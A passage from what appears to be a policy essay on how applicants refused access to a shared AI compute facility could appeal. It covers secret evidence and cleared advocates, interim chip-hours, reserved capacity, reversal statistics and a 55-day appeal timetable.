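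Since the late 1990s, Britain has used security-cleared advocates to represent people who cannot see the secret evidence against them, mainly in immigration and terrorism cases. After reading the evidence, an advocate normally cannot discuss the case with the client, who may be the only person with an innocent explanation. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights therefore required that detainees be told enough of the case against them to give the advocate useful instructions. A shared compute facility that used such advocates would also have to decide who clears them, because China would not trust an advocate approved only by the United States.

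If a case about an export decision reaches an American court, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may show classified evidence to the judge in private, without the company present, so the law relies on the judge to assess that evidence.

For most refusals, a summary and a panel that reads the whole file should be enough. An advocate is worth the extra risk when the office wants to ban someone for years. Evidence that the panel is not allowed to read should not count, as at the review board. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in its second Kadi judgment, in 2013, that judges must decide on the material they have seen.

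A company could submit ten disguised jobs, appeal each refusal and learn from the results alone which disguises failed. The panel should therefore hear related refusals together and give one set of reasons.

### Hours that cannot be returned

If the start-up wins its appeal after six months, the office can give it chips but cannot undo a rival's head start. Fixed application dates can quickly add to the delay. Successful applicants to the call that EuroHPC JU (2025) opened in February 2025 could start on 15 August. An applicant wrongly refused in that round who reapplied in September would have started six months later. In 2026 applicants still wait four months for a decision on ordinary projects and six for the largest, according to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* (2026).

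Interim access during an appeal would reduce the loss. EuroHPC approves Fast Lane requests within four working days and grants the hours for up to three months, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. An allocation of the same size, 50,000 chip-hours, would be about 7 x 10^22 FLOP on the imaginary facility, so the start-up could complete more than a quarter of its run while it appealed. These hours should count towards its cumulative budget, or applicants might file hopeless appeals to get them. Interim access works only when the dispute is about size. It would be reckless for the South African institute's flu model, which needs just 125 chip-hours, because the interim allocation would cover the whole run.

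Winners also need chips to come back to. When EuroHPC JU (2024) invited proposals for AI projects, it granted hours in order of application until none were left, so a late winner could have found the machines full. HRB (2026), Ireland's public funder of health research, times its appeals so that a successful applicant can rejoin the same competition. A pool could reserve 1 percent of its capacity for winners:

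10,000 x 8,760 x 0.01 = 876,000 chip-hours a year,

enough for four runs at the updated ceiling. The reserved chips need not stand idle, because they can run jobs that staff can pause without harm.

A fast track for applicants who win their appeals ties up less compute than a reserve, but it delays other applicants who did nothing wrong. It is fairest for small jobs, on which EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access* already promises decisions within two working days.

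Published statistics don't help the start-up, but they can improve later decisions. Suppose the office refuses 200 projects a year, 30 applicants appeal and six win. The panel has reversed 20 percent of the refusals it reviewed but only 3 percent of all refusals, so the office should publish both figures, along with the grounds and the time each case took. A low reversal rate could mean that the office decides well or that the panel defers to it too readily. Outside experts could tell the difference by reviewing a sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

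### Fifty-five days

European research funders now give applicants about two weeks to file. Eureka cut its limit to 12 days in January 2026, and a month later EIT Food's *Appeal Procedure/Redress Mechanism* (2026) lengthened its own from five days to 15. With a two-week limit, an appeal could run as follows:

| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | the office sends notice of a refusal, with its reasons and possible changes |
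| 10 | the start-up answers or amends the project |
| 15 | the office confirms or withdraws the refusal; if it does neither, the case goes to the panel |
| 29 | the start-up appeals |
| 32 | the panel checks its members for conflicts of interest and rules on interim access |
| 39 | the panel receives the full file, and the start-up receives any summary of secret evidence |
| 46 | the panel hears both sides by video |
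| 53 | the panel decides and gives written reasons |
| 55 | if the start-up wins, its job starts on the reserved chips |

A start-up that answers in two days and appeals the day after the final decision would finish in about five weeks. If each of the three panel members spends three days on a case, 30 appeals a year would take 270 days of work, a little more than one full-time job.

The same steps would follow a refusal by the review board. The panel could order the office to run a job in the facility, but if the dispute is about letting dangerous weights leave, it should only send the question back to the board, because their release can't be undone. During an outbreak, one expert and the arbitrator could hear an appeal over a vaccine project within five days.
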